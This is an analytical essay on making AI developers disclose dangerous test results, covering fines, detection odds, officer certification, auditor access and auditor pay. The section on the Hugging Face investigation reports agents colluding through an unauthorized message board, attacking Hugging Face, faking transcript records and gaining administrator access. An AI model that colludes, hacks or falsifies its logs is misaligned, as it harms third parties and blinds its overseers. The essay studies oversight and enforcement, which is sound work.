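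Economists had found much the same pattern in *costly-verification* models, where one party knows something that another can check only at a cost. The best known are Townsend's *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979), Border and Sobel's *Samurai Accountant* (1987), and Mookherjee and Png's *Optimal Auditing, Insurance, and Redistribution* (1989). According to Kaplow and Shavell, this literature generally favors the heaviest penalties for lying, none for telling the truth, and more audits of reports that lead to lower payments. A recent version, *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026), considers people who may understate their assets to qualify for a benefit. The agency can commit in advance to an audit rate for each type of report, and it penalizes the false reports it detects.

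The commitment matters because if every developer is honest, audits find no false reports, and an agency short of money will want to audit less. Developers that foresee this will start to lie. In another recent model, *Optimal Regulation and Information Institutions with Hidden Network Equilibria* (2026), audits deter false reports only if the government commits to an audit rate beforehand and can collect the fines.

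### Adding the cost of disclosure

The offender in these models faces only the penalty. A developer also bears the disclosure cost (D), such as delays and lost sales. The condition below extends Kaplow and Shavell's by adding D, so it does not appear in their paper.

A developer that reports a finding loses r + D. If it hides the finding, it loses nothing with probability 1 − p, and s + D with probability p, because discovery brings the disclosure cost as well as the penalty. Reporting is at least as good when r + D ≤ p(s + D), or

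r ≤ ps − (1 − p)D.

The last term is the disclosure cost that a developer can expect to avoid by keeping quiet. In the earlier example, with D at $100 million and a 30% chance of discovery, disclosing the finding cost the developer $70 million more than hiding it. The fine has to be about $233 million to close that gap, because the developer would pay it only 30% of the time.

*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) derives a condition of the same form for AI agents that report on their own proposed actions. An agent gains V if a bad proposal gets through and loses L if an audit exposes it. Leaving aside the cost of preparing a report, an agent has no expected gain from misreporting when the detection probability times (V + L) is at least V. For a developer, D replaces V, because the gain from lying is avoiding D.

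Now let D be $500 million and r zero. A concealment penalty of $1 million, the maximum for a first violation under the state laws, deters concealment only if the detection probability is at least 500/501, or 99.8%. With a penalty of $600 million, the required detection probability falls to 500/1,100, or about 45%. The EU caps fines at 3% of annual revenue, so it could impose a penalty of that size on a company with $20 billion in revenue. If the detection probability is 30%, the penalty has to be about $1.17 billion.

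| Detection probability | Smallest effective fine if D is $100 million | Smallest effective fine if D is $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $900 million | $4.5 billion |
| 30% | $233 million | $1.17 billion |
| 50% | $100 million | $500 million |
| 80% | $25 million | $125 million |

Better detection reduces the required fine quickly. Going from 10% to 30% cuts it by about three-quarters, while halving D only halves it.

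With D at $500 million, detection at 30% and a $600 million fine, the largest r that works is minus $170 million, so the government would have to pay the developer at least $170 million to report. Kaplow and Shavell note that rewards for honesty could improve their scheme in theory, though governments do not usually offer them. Paying companies for having built a dangerous model would be hard to defend.

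The disclosure cost, D, also changes the audit rates for graded reports. If a severe finding has a D of $500 million in addition to its $300 million self-report penalty, the audit rate for clean reports must rise from 50% to 73%. Without the self-report penalty, the required rate falls to 45%. Penalizing self-reports therefore makes honesty considerably harder to enforce when disclosure is already expensive.

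D may differ between a developer that reports a finding and one that others expose. A scandal could make exposure more costly. If it raises the loss from $500 million to $750 million, the fine needed at 30% detection drops from $1.17 billion to about $920 million. But exposure comes later than reporting, and by then the developer may have sold the model for a year. If those sales reduce the loss from exposure to $250 million, the fine has to be about $1.42 billion.

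Rivals can also add to D by speeding up their own research after a warning. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious flaws in widely used software. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing". *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) uses the episode to introduce a model of two laboratories, though public records do not show whether the warning changed OpenAI's plans. In the model, one laboratory has evidence of a danger and can publish a warning that helps defenders protect themselves. The other concludes from the warning that the first may be ahead, and decides whether to speed up its own research. A laboratory with a real lead has more to lose if its rival speeds up, so it withholds warnings more often. A fine based on the average developer's D may therefore be too small to deter the developer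 with the most advanced model from hiding a finding.

Ding also finds that rewarding disclosure can intensify the race. Over part of the model's range, doubling a laboratory's total return to reporting doubles both the number of warnings and the chance that each one makes the rival speed up, so acceleration becomes four times as common. A fine for silence would probably have a similar effect, since it also makes reporting more attractive relative to silence. Adding a narrower confidential channel can sharply reduce the chance that each public warning sets off a race, which is another reason to let developers send sensitive findings to a government office first.

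### Why the fine may not work as calculated

Becker's argument for large fines and rare inspections depends on the offender's ability to pay. With D at $500 million and a 2% detection probability, the fine would have to be $24.5 billion. Trout (2025) considers which AI companies could survive a sudden liability of about $20 billion in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon almost certainly could. Smaller startups probably could not, and OpenAI and Anthropic would have depended on investors' willingness to supply more money. Those judgments rest on company finances from mid-2025, which are now out of date, but ability to pay still limits how far fines can deter any smaller developer. If a company has only $300 million to lose, a fine above that amount does not deter it further, so with D at $500 million the detection probability has to be at least 62.5%.

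Penalizing concealment itself helps somewhat with this problem. Polinsky and Shavell compare two ways to penalize a firm for storing chemicals in a substandard tank that has a 10% chance of rupturing and causing $10 million of harm. A penalty imposed after a rupture must be $10 million, but a penalty for using the tank only needs to be $1 million, which the owner is more likely to have. Similarly, a penalty for hiding a finding can apply before anyone has been harmed, when the company still has money. A developer facing ruin after a catastrophe would have little reason to worry about an additional fine.

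A very low chance of detection is also a poor deterrent because managers may ignore it. Trout reviews evidence that people often treat very small risks as zero, and that similar biases affect decisions inside firms. Managers also tend to hold a post for only a few years, so a finding may come to light after the person who hid it has left. Polinsky and Shavell note that behavior depends on the detection probability that offenders perceive. A regulator that doubles its audits without telling developers may see no change for some time.

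Auditors can miss hidden findings, and they can accuse developers that have none. If they examine 45% of developers' models and overlook a third of the hidden findings, audits detect only 30% of hidden findings. The fine must then be so large that false accusations become expensive. If auditors wrongly accuse 2% of the honest developers they examine, a $1.17 billion fine exposes each honest developer to an expected loss of about $10 million. Polinsky and Shavell show that both kinds of error weaken deterrence, since a false accusation reduces the difference between what honest and dishonest parties expect to pay. They add that protecting honest parties can justify a substantially lower fine when those parties are numerous and dislike risk. An appeal with access to the test records would also protect honest developers, though it would delay the penalty.

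Discovery does not always lead to a penalty. If regulators collect a fine in only half the cases that come to light, the fine needed at 30% detection doubles to $2.33 billion. Some cases may go unpunished because the law does not cover them, as California's did not cover the Hugging Face intrusion. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that State Senator Scott Wiener considers that gap a mistake. The governor had vetoed an earlier, broader bill before signing the law. Even when the law does apply, somebody must act on an alleged breach. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes a complaint by a watchdog group, the Midas Project, that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including ones on loss of control.

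California opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion in August 2026 and served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The state sued OpenAI over the hacking incidents on November 15. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The suit may show other developers the penalties they could face if similar conduct is exposed, but a court has yet to decide it.

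Regulators may also hesitate to use the penalties they have. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues that no system of governance can prevent every failure, so a severe penalty for an isolated failure is hard to justify. Regulators' enforcement policies often state or imply that a company that followed official guidance will only have to fix the problem. That is reasonable for an accident, but deliberately hiding a finding is a different kind of failure, and defining it in law as a separate offense would make it easier to punish heavily.

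If the penalty for self-reporting rises with the severity of the reported finding, a developer has a reason to understate what it found. In the graded example, a developer with a severe finding immediately saves $200 million by calling it moderate, and only the 40% audit rate keeps this from being profitable. If the actual rate falls to 30%, the developer understates the finding because it expects to pay $250 million instead of the $300 million for reporting accurately. Setting the self-report penalty to zero for every grade would remove this incentive, but D would still be larger for worse findings, so a developer whose model broke into seven of ten test networks might report only three.

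If every concealment carries the same maximum fine, a developer that has already hidden a moderate finding has little more to lose by hiding a severe one. Polinsky and Shavell discuss this as a problem of *marginal deterrence*, the incentive to choose a lesser offense over a greater one. One remedy may be to reserve the maximum fine for hiding severe findings, though deterring minor lies would then require more audits.

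Finally, competent people can disagree about whether there is a finding. Suppose the model breaks into seven networks only after testers fix a fault in its software tools by hand. Some staff may think the result shows a dangerous capability, and others may think the testers did the difficult part. If the company reports nothing and a regulator later agrees with the first group, a billion-dollar fine would punish a defensible judgment. The threat of such fines would also lead cautious developers to report almost everything.

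Kaplow and Shavell recognize that some people do not know the nature of what they have done. Higher penalties for false reports would push them to find out, but finding out can cost more than it saves. For AI tests, it may be better to punish developers for false or missing facts but not for how they interpret them. Once a result passed a stated level, the developer would have to report the score, the number of attempts, the tools and the testers' interventions. It could add that it considered the result harmless. A regulator might disagree and restrict the model, but it would fine the developer only for omitting or falsifying facts.

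### Suspension and personal liability

A regulator can penalize a developer without collecting money from it. Polinsky and Shavell discuss several sanctions, including the loss of a business's right to operate in a particular field. The obvious version for AI is to suspend permission to deploy a model. If the model earns $100 million a month in profit, a 12-month suspension costs the developer $1.2 billion, slightly more than the fine required at 30% detection. The more successful the model, the greater both this loss and the temptation to hide a finding about it. A startup without much cash can still lose its permission to deploy, although a long suspension might bankrupt it, and the penalty can't exceed the company's value.

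*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes acting earlier, before a model is trained. A government would authorize developers to train potentially risky models only if they submit to oversight, and it could set the same condition for access to the newest AI chips. Since these chips are scarce, losing access could set a developer back by a whole generation of models.

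Suspending a model hurts people who did nothing wrong. If hospitals and banks depend on the model, officials will be reluctant to switch it off, and the developer will know this. Delaying the developer's next model is a more believable threat, because nobody depends on that model yet. Permission to deploy also exists only where a law requires it, and the American state laws on incident reporting do not set up a licensing system.

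Personal liability targets the people who decide what the company reports. A company can cut an employee's pay or dismiss them, but these penalties may be too weak when hiding a finding would save the company hundreds of millions of dollars, and it may not want to punish the employee at all. Polinsky and Shavell argue that the threat of prison can help when an employee could cause far more harm than they could ever pay for. They would still use fines as fully as possible first, because imprisonment is costly to society. Kaplow and Shavell add that a prison term for failing to report adds no such cost if it persuades everyone to report, because nobody then serves it. If audits are sometimes wrong, however, some honest people might still be imprisoned.

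Officers' *certification* establishes in advance who is responsible. A named executive signs a statement that the company's report is complete, and faces personal penalties for knowingly signing a false one. The chief executives and finance chiefs of American public companies already certify their financial reports this way. Britain's financial regulator has conduct rules for senior managers. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* notes that firms must report breaches of these rules, which can lead to penalties.

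An AI company's officer would certify a list of every dangerous-capability test the company ran, including abandoned ones, and confirm that the report omits no known finding. The signature makes it harder for executives to blame one another. It also gives the officer a reason to question the testing staff before signing and to ask each team leader for a similar statement.

The penalty for an officer can be much smaller than the company's, because the officer bears only a small part of D. Suppose disclosure would cut the value of an executive's shares and bonus by $5 million. If hiding the finding has a 30% chance of being detected, a personal penalty worth about $12 million makes disclosure the better choice. For a founder who would lose $50 million, the penalty has to be worth about $117 million, and a ban from running an AI company may be more practical than a fine.

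Companies can undo a personal fine by paying it for the officer. Polinsky and Shavell point out that it makes little difference how the law divides a fine between a firm and its employee if their contract can divide it again. A certification rule should therefore forbid reimbursement or rely on penalties that the company cannot bear for the officer, such as disqualification or prison. Officers should also remain liable after they leave, since a hidden finding may take years to surface.

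Certification is less effective if an officer can sign truthfully only because nobody ran a serious test. Limiting liability to knowing falsehoods protects officers who make honest mistakes, but it also rewards those who avoid learning too much. Having the officer sign a list of the tests helps, because a regulator can then ask why a short list of weak tests didn't include stronger ones.

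## Giving auditors the access and the incentive to find hidden results

A penalty for hiding a result deters a developer only if someone is likely to discover it, and that depends heavily on auditors. Auditors need access to evidence the developer hasn't chosen for them, and a reason to keep looking when the first answers seem satisfactory. At present, developers largely decide who audits them and what the auditors see.

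### Telling a hidden finding from an absent one

If a developer reports that its model broke into one of ten test networks, the model may be that weak. But the developer may have left out a stronger test in which the model broke into seven, or may never have run a stronger test.

An auditor would start with the test logs, which automatically record the model version, tools, number of attempts and result for each run. A complete log would show the seven successes. But a developer that drops a result from its report might drop it from the log too, so the auditor also needs records that the company keeps for other purposes, just as an accountant checks a company's books against its bank statements. Large tests use expensive chips, and scheduling and billing records show who used them and for how long. If the test networks ran for three days and the log contains no result for those days, the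 auditor can ask about that gap.

Training records show which versions of the model existed and how they differed. Auditors can use them to check whether the developer tested an early version and released a stronger one, or trained the model to refuse hacking requests before the test, which lowers the score without removing the skill. Internal messages show what people believed at the time. If an engineer proposed a hundred attempts and a manager refused because the result might delay the release, the weak test was deliberate. Interviews can reveal what nobody wrote down, though staff will probably say less with a manager in the room.

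If nobody tested the model properly, no record can show what it can do, so the auditor has to test it. The auditor needs the right version of the model, good tools, many attempts and preferably a copy without the training and filters that make it refuse. If the auditor gets a much higher score than the developer did, the developer may only have tested hastily, but the audit has still revealed the dangerous capability.

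Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose giving auditors access to most of this evidence. That access would include the inner workings of models, training processes, the company's allocation of computing power, governance records and staff interviews. To protect trade secrets, a few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material at the company's offices under a strict confidentiality agreement. Brundage and colleagues suggest having an AI system summarize material that is too sensitive to share at all. A summary protects less well against concealment, because the auditor can't easily tell what it leaves out.

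Brundage and colleagues also define four "AI Assurance Levels", which describe how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company gives them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. Level 1 is the best of current practice, and they recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI generally. Level 2, their near-term goal for the leading companies, involves more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a review of the whole organization. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, and only at level 4 could auditors rule out materially significant deception by the company. A regulator that sets its fines on the assumption that audits will almost certainly find a hidden result is therefore relying on audits that nobody can yet carry out.

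### Preserving records and timing audits

Auditors can't examine logs that the developer has deleted. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about an agent's tools, and give them to incident investigators on request. For dangerous-capability tests, a duty to keep these records would have to start when the test does. Otherwise, the developer could let its routine deletion policy erase the evidence before an investigation begins. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is already a crime in the US, punishable by up to 20 years in prison, but prosecutors have to prove that the obstruction was intentional.

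Keeping logs longer can replace some audits. Suppose a developer deletes its logs after 90 days, and an audit finds any hidden result whose log still exists. If the annual audit always takes place on the same date, the developer can run its riskiest tests just afterwards and delete the logs before the next audit. An audit on a random date has about a 25% chance of falling within the 90 days after a given test. Four random audits a year raise the chance to 68%. If the developer must keep logs for five years, one audit a year is enough, whatever its date.

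A rule could also treat a missing test log as if it contained the worst result the test could have produced. Billing records would still prove that the test took place, so the developer would gain nothing by deleting the log. Because logs are sometimes lost by accident, the rule would need an exception for a developer that promptly reports a loss and lets the auditor repeat the test.

Random audits are hard to prepare for, but they may come when there is little to find. Triggered audits follow an event such as a release, an incident or an insider's complaint, when there is more to find, but a developer can avoid some triggers. If only a release triggers an audit, a company can use a dangerous model internally for a year without being audited. Computing power used in training is a better trigger for such a model, since it doesn't depend on the company's release plans. A regulator still needs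 some random audits to cover developers whose activities don't trigger any.

Brundage and colleagues propose combining periodic deep reviews, reviews after major changes and continuous automated monitoring. They also propose that an audit's conclusions lapse when their assumptions no longer hold. METR, a non-profit organization that evaluates AI models, has tried a company-wide review. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) credits this deep access with allowing METR to make a statement about risk without the caveats that earlier projects had needed. For risks from misaligned models, METR also considers periodic reviews of a company much more promising than assessments of one model when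 it goes on sale.

### What the Hugging Face investigators could examine

The outside investigation of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident shows how much access a cooperative company will allow and the limits of voluntary access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in July and August. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had communicated through an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

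| Subject | What the investigators had | What they lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' actions | About 1,300 transcripts with unedited reasoning | Small parts of most transcripts |
| Agents' messages | 1.2 million entries from the main message board | Some messages sent through other channels |
| Models | GPT-5.6 Sol, which made up about 5% of the agents | The main model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted |
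| OpenAI's systems | Datasets supplied on request | Direct access |
| Period | June 26 to July 13 | Earlier incidents in training, and a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems |

OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out that the data was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts selected by a simpler search. To test the new set, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and looked in the transcripts for the action that had sent each one. They estimated that the agents in their data were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. An auditor could check test results in the same way, by picking random jobs from the billing records and looking for a logged result for each.

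The agents had made the records less reliable. In more than 7% of the transcripts, agents had faked the record so that they appeared to run one command while running another. All the successful fakes that METR found were small experiments. But by July 19, agents had gained administrator access to the system that held the message board, and OpenAI didn't copy the board until July 20. METR thought it unlikely that agents had altered the board much but couldn't rule it out. Rules on preserving records usually guard against dishonest staff, but when AI agents are involved, developers also need to store the logs where the models can't reach them.

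The amount of data caused another problem. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), so the investigators delegated much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. It made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing. METR found no case of it lying but was not confident it would have noticed one. Using another company's model for part of the work would reduce this risk, if the developer agreed to share its transcripts externally.

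OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, mostly about the agents' behavior. The questions did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned fixes. They also did not cover what the company had known beforehand, which matters most for disclosure. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a *New York Times* report, based on company emails, that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before the hack. An auditor with a right to internal messages could have looked for those emails. The investigators did speak to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, but those conversations were about the incident and the data.

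OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report. For example, it limited direct quotations of the models' reasoning to thirty. In return, METR could state whether OpenAI had removed anything important to its conclusions that the text did not describe, and it said OpenAI had not. This safeguard is useful because the investigators would withhold that statement if a company quietly cut the worst finding. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* still blamed OpenAI for "extremely restrictive terms", and wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the US agency that investigates plane crashes.

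### Audit duties in December 2026

Illinois is the first American state to make audits compulsory. From 2028, large frontier developers must hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance with the state's AI safety law (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The California and New York laws contain no such requirement, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes a wider shift from self-reporting to independent verification.

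A compliance audit is narrower than a search for hidden findings. If a developer's safety framework requires only a weak hacking test, an auditor could confirm that the developer ran that test. The audit would still catch a developer that misreported the score.

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models under Article 91 of the EU AI Act. If that information is not enough to judge compliance, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can appoint independent experts, request access to the model, including its source code, and fine a developer that refuses. The developer does not choose or pay the evaluator. But the Commission decides case by case whether to evaluate a model, so a developer that attracts no suspicion may never face an evaluation.

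Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed the voluntary White House accord of September 2026. It promises an "independent external auditor" to assess whether each company's internal controls work (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). A committee of the company's board would evaluate the auditor's reports. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball reports that the White House announced no way to enforce it.

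The accord originally had no deadlines, but the White House published some on December 3. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company is to hire its auditor by December 31, 2026 and have minimum internal standards for its technical safety controls by January 31, 2027. The auditors may therefore start work before there are standards to check, and there is no deadline for finishing an audit.

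### Who pays the auditor, and what happens after a miss

Access is of little use if an auditor has an incentive not to find anything. When a developer chooses and pays its auditor, the auditor may lose the client if it reports a hidden result and usually loses nothing if it overlooks one. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties, that standard contracts prevent companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and that people wait before moving between developers and audit firms. They also call for urgent work on other ways of paying auditors.

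Refusing payment removes only part of an auditor's conflict of interest. METR took no fee for the Hugging Face investigation, although it accepted about $400,000 in free computing credits for the analysis. But it still needs developers to keep inviting it. METR acknowledges that it knew it might discourage companies from allowing such investigations, and that this influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions. An auditor with a legal right of entry would not have to consider how the wording of a report might affect its chances of being invited back.

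A government could instead pay auditors itself, for example by rewarding them for each violation they catch. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) compares this "bounty" with a "vigilant incentive", a payment that every auditor receives but loses if the government discovers that it missed unsafe behavior. The auditors in the paper are private regulators, which the government licenses and AI companies must hire.

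In the model, each auditor first decides whether to invest in good detection methods. A strong auditor earns one unit less profit than a weak one, which never catches an unsafe company, but catches one 60% of the time in the main example. The companies see which type of auditor they face and then decide whether to develop their AI safely. They compete in pairs for a large prize, and skipping safety makes a company 1.5 times as fast but carries a 60% risk of disaster. An auditor that catches an unsafe company slows it to half the speed of a safe one.

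With a government payment of 1.2 units, the auditors' profits are as follows.

| Companies' behavior | Bounty, strong auditor | Bounty, weak auditor | Withdrawn payment, strong auditor | Withdrawn payment, weak auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a strong auditor | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The bottom row matters most because it describes companies that respond to the risk of detection. Under a bounty, a strong auditor deters them from behaving unsafely, so it catches nobody and loses its investment. Auditors do better by staying weak, and the companies remain unsafe. If the government instead withdraws payment after a miss, a strong auditor earns 0.2 and a weak one earns nothing, so auditors do better by investing. The payment only has to exceed the extra cost of being strong, which is one unit.

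Bova and colleagues also simulated 50 auditors and 50 companies that gradually copy whichever strategies earn more. In the long run, no auditors invested under bounties, while many, but not all, did when payments could be withdrawn. Part of the shortfall arises because a weak auditor still collects the full 1.2 once companies behave safely regardless of the auditor (top row), so auditors grow complacent and unsafe companies can return. Larger payments produce more strong auditors but also slow down companies whose work carries little risk.

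The model assumes that the government always learns of a miss, which is doubtful for hidden findings. If the government learns of only a quarter of the cases in which it should withdraw payment, the payment has to exceed four units instead of one, because a weak auditor keeps its money in the other three-quarters. The model also leaves out false accusations. An auditor that loses money only when it misses something could protect itself by calling every company unsafe, so its pay should depend on both misses and false accusations.

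Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested a scheme of this kind in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. In the Indian state of Gujarat, certain factories had to submit yearly pollution audits, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Working with the state's environmental regulator, the researchers placed 233 of 473 factories under new rules for two years. The regulator randomly assigned auditors to these factories and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated some of the auditors' measurements, and in the second year the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

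Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke. Independent measurements put the true share at 59%. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. The factories then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. Auditors who worked under both sets of rules were more truthful under the new ones, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest people. Because the researchers changed several rules together, the experiment can't show exactly how much each contributed.

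A similar scheme for AI could assign auditors at random and pay them from a levy on developers. It would be harder to run than in Gujarat, because few organizations can audit a frontier developer and many of their staff have worked for one. Brundage and colleagues also want a body that oversees the auditors and can revoke their accreditation, modeled on the one that supervises the auditors of American public companies. The new body's staff could repeat a random sample of capability tests, as the engineers in Gujarat repeated smoke readings. Developers would have to preserve each tested version of a model and let those staff run it. OpenAI's encrypted copy of the main model in the Hugging Face attack would not have been enough, because the investigators could not use it.

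## Keeping developers testing when bad results must be reported

An auditor can find a result that a developer left out of its report, but a duty to report bad results also gives developers a reason to run fewer tests.

### When a test isn't worth running

Suppose a thorough test of a new model costs $5 million. A good result would earn the developer $50 million, perhaps by reassuring large customers. There is a 20% chance of a bad result, which would cost $500 million if the developer had to disclose it. Suppose also that customers and officials treat an untested model as safe, so a developer that skips the test neither gains nor loses.

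If the developer may keep quiet about a bad result, an 80% chance of gaining $50 million, minus the test's $5 million cost, gives testing an expected value of $35 million. If it must disclose, a 20% chance of losing $500 million turns that into an expected loss of $65 million. A developer that cares only about money will then skip the test and have no result to report.

The developers with the most worrying models have the strongest reason to stop testing. A developer usually has some idea of what a test will show, from its previous model and from watching the new one train. With these figures and mandatory disclosure, a developer gains from testing only if it thinks the chance of a bad result is below about 8%.

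The answer changes if outsiders think differently about untested models.

| How outsiders treat an untested model | Value of skipping the test | Value of testing, with mandatory disclosure | Gain from testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| As safe | $0 | −$65 million | −$65 million |
| As an average risk | −$60 million | −$65 million | −$5 million |
| As dangerous | −$500 million | −$65 million | $435 million |

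The middle row applies if the developer's losses rise in proportion to the risk outsiders perceive. American state laws are closest to the top row, because they don't keep a model off the market when its developer has skipped a particular test.

### What Polinsky and Shavell found

Polinsky and Shavell's model of dangerous products has a different baseline from the $65 million example, because its buyers assign untested products the average risk. Each firm sells a different product and doesn't know at first how much harm, h, the product will cause. It can find out by testing, at a cost that varies between firms, and can prove the result to buyers. Buyers know how harm varies across products, but not how much any one product will cause or whether the firm has tested it.

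Under mandatory disclosure, buyers conclude that a silent firm has not tested, and they expect the average harm, E(h). If π(h) is the firm's profit when buyers expect harm h, a test is worth

E[π(h)] − π(E(h))

before subtracting its cost. This is always positive in the model, because a firm that knows its result can set a better price. Some firms therefore test even when they must disclose.

Under voluntary disclosure, a silent firm may not have tested or may be hiding a bad result, so buyers expect more than the average harm from it. Firms gain more from testing than they would under mandatory disclosure, partly because they can hide a bad result and partly because buyers will suspect them of hiding one even if they don't test.

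Extra testing can leave society better or worse off. In two of Polinsky and Shavell's numerical cases, a product causes harm of either 4 or 6. Nine in ten buyers value it at 5 and the rest at 7. Testing costs 0.2 for half the firms and 1 for the others. The two cases differ only in how many products cause the lower harm.

| | 80% of products less harmful | 25% of products less harmful |
|---|---|---|
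| Value of a test, mandatory disclosure | 0.22 | 0.175 |
| Value of a test, voluntary disclosure | 0.53 | 0.218 |
| Who tests, mandatory disclosure | Firms with cheap tests | Nobody |
| Who tests, voluntary disclosure | Firms with cheap tests | Firms with cheap tests |
| Social welfare, mandatory disclosure | 0.79 | 0.15 |
| Social welfare, voluntary disclosure | 0.70 | 0.163 |

When most products are less harmful, the same firms test whether disclosure is mandatory or voluntary, and mandatory disclosure is better because buyers also learn the bad results. When most products are more harmful, mandatory disclosure makes a test worth slightly less than the lowest cost of testing, so testing stops. Under voluntary disclosure, some firms still test and those with good results publish them, so people who would have avoided these products untested can safely buy them.

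All of that gain comes from good news. For dangerous AI capabilities, bad news is more useful because it lets governments and defenders prepare. The model also includes only harm to buyers, while most victims of an AI-assisted attack would have no connection to the developer. The model's case for allowing silence is therefore weaker for AI than for consumer products.

A better argument for letting developers withhold test results is that a developer that tests and keeps quiet still learns what its model can do and can add safeguards, which it couldn't do without testing. Bar-Gill and Porat (2017), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, similarly find that voluntary disclosure becomes more attractive when the seller can invest in the property before selling it. The public would still have to trust the developer to act on what it learned.

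### Strict liability

A firm under strict liability pays for all the harm its product causes, however careful it was. Buyers who expect full compensation don't care about the risk, so a firm gains no sales by hiding a bad result. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that mandatory and voluntary disclosure are equivalent under this rule. The firm still has some reason to test, because knowing its likely compensation costs helps it set its price. Under a negligence rule, a firm pays only if it was careless. Firms in the model take enough care to avoid paying, so buyers bear the harm and the testing problem remains.

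Strict liability can even make a firm want to reveal bad news. If buyers can protect themselves, a warning reduces the compensation the firm has to pay. A strictly liable AI developer would want hospitals to fix any software that its model could break into.

The equivalence depends on full compensation, which no developer could pay after a catastrophe. And customers are only one source of the disclosure cost. If a regulator would delay the model after a bad report, the developer still gains by staying silent.

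### Earlier results that seem to conflict

Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, concluded that, paradoxically, a seller will fail to test and disclose only if disclosure is mandatory. They assumed that testing is free. Without a disclosure duty, buyers have no reason to think that a silent seller skipped a free test, so they assume the worst, as in the unraveling argument, and the seller does better to test and publish. With a duty that sellers obey, buyers infer from silence only that the seller didn't test, so they no longer assume the worst.

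Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, found instead that voluntary disclosure makes people investigate too much, and he favored mandatory disclosure for sellers. Bar-Gill and Porat point out that his seller has all the bargaining power and initially knows no more than the buyer. Such a seller can capture the full value of useful information, so it needs no further reward for finding it. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, a firm charges every buyer the same price and usually captures only part of the value. If demand is linear, a test under mandatory disclosure is worth exactly half as much to the firm as to society, so the firm tests too little. Letting it hide bad results makes testing more attractive, which can offset this shortfall.

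Bar-Gill and Porat consider a homeowner who suspects that there is water under the house. If the owner must disclose a surveyor's report, an owner with strong suspicions may not hire a surveyor, so that buyers assume the house is an ordinary one. A developer that suspects its model is dangerous has much the same reason not to test it. Bar-Gill and Porat suggest requiring disclosure only after the sale, which encourages more investigation than requiring it beforehand. For an AI model, that could mean warning people only after the harm had begun.

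### What developers test and publish

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) records what nine developers had published about tests of their main models by June 3, 2026. Several developers have since released newer models. Google's entries draw partly on a report about the earlier Gemini 3 Pro.

| Developer and model | Biology and chemistry | Hacking | Automating AI research | Scheming or deception | Methods used to draw out capabilities |
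|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Extra reasoning time, tools, versions without refusals |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Repeated attempts, tools, versions with fewer refusals |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Extra reasoning time, tools, series of prompts |
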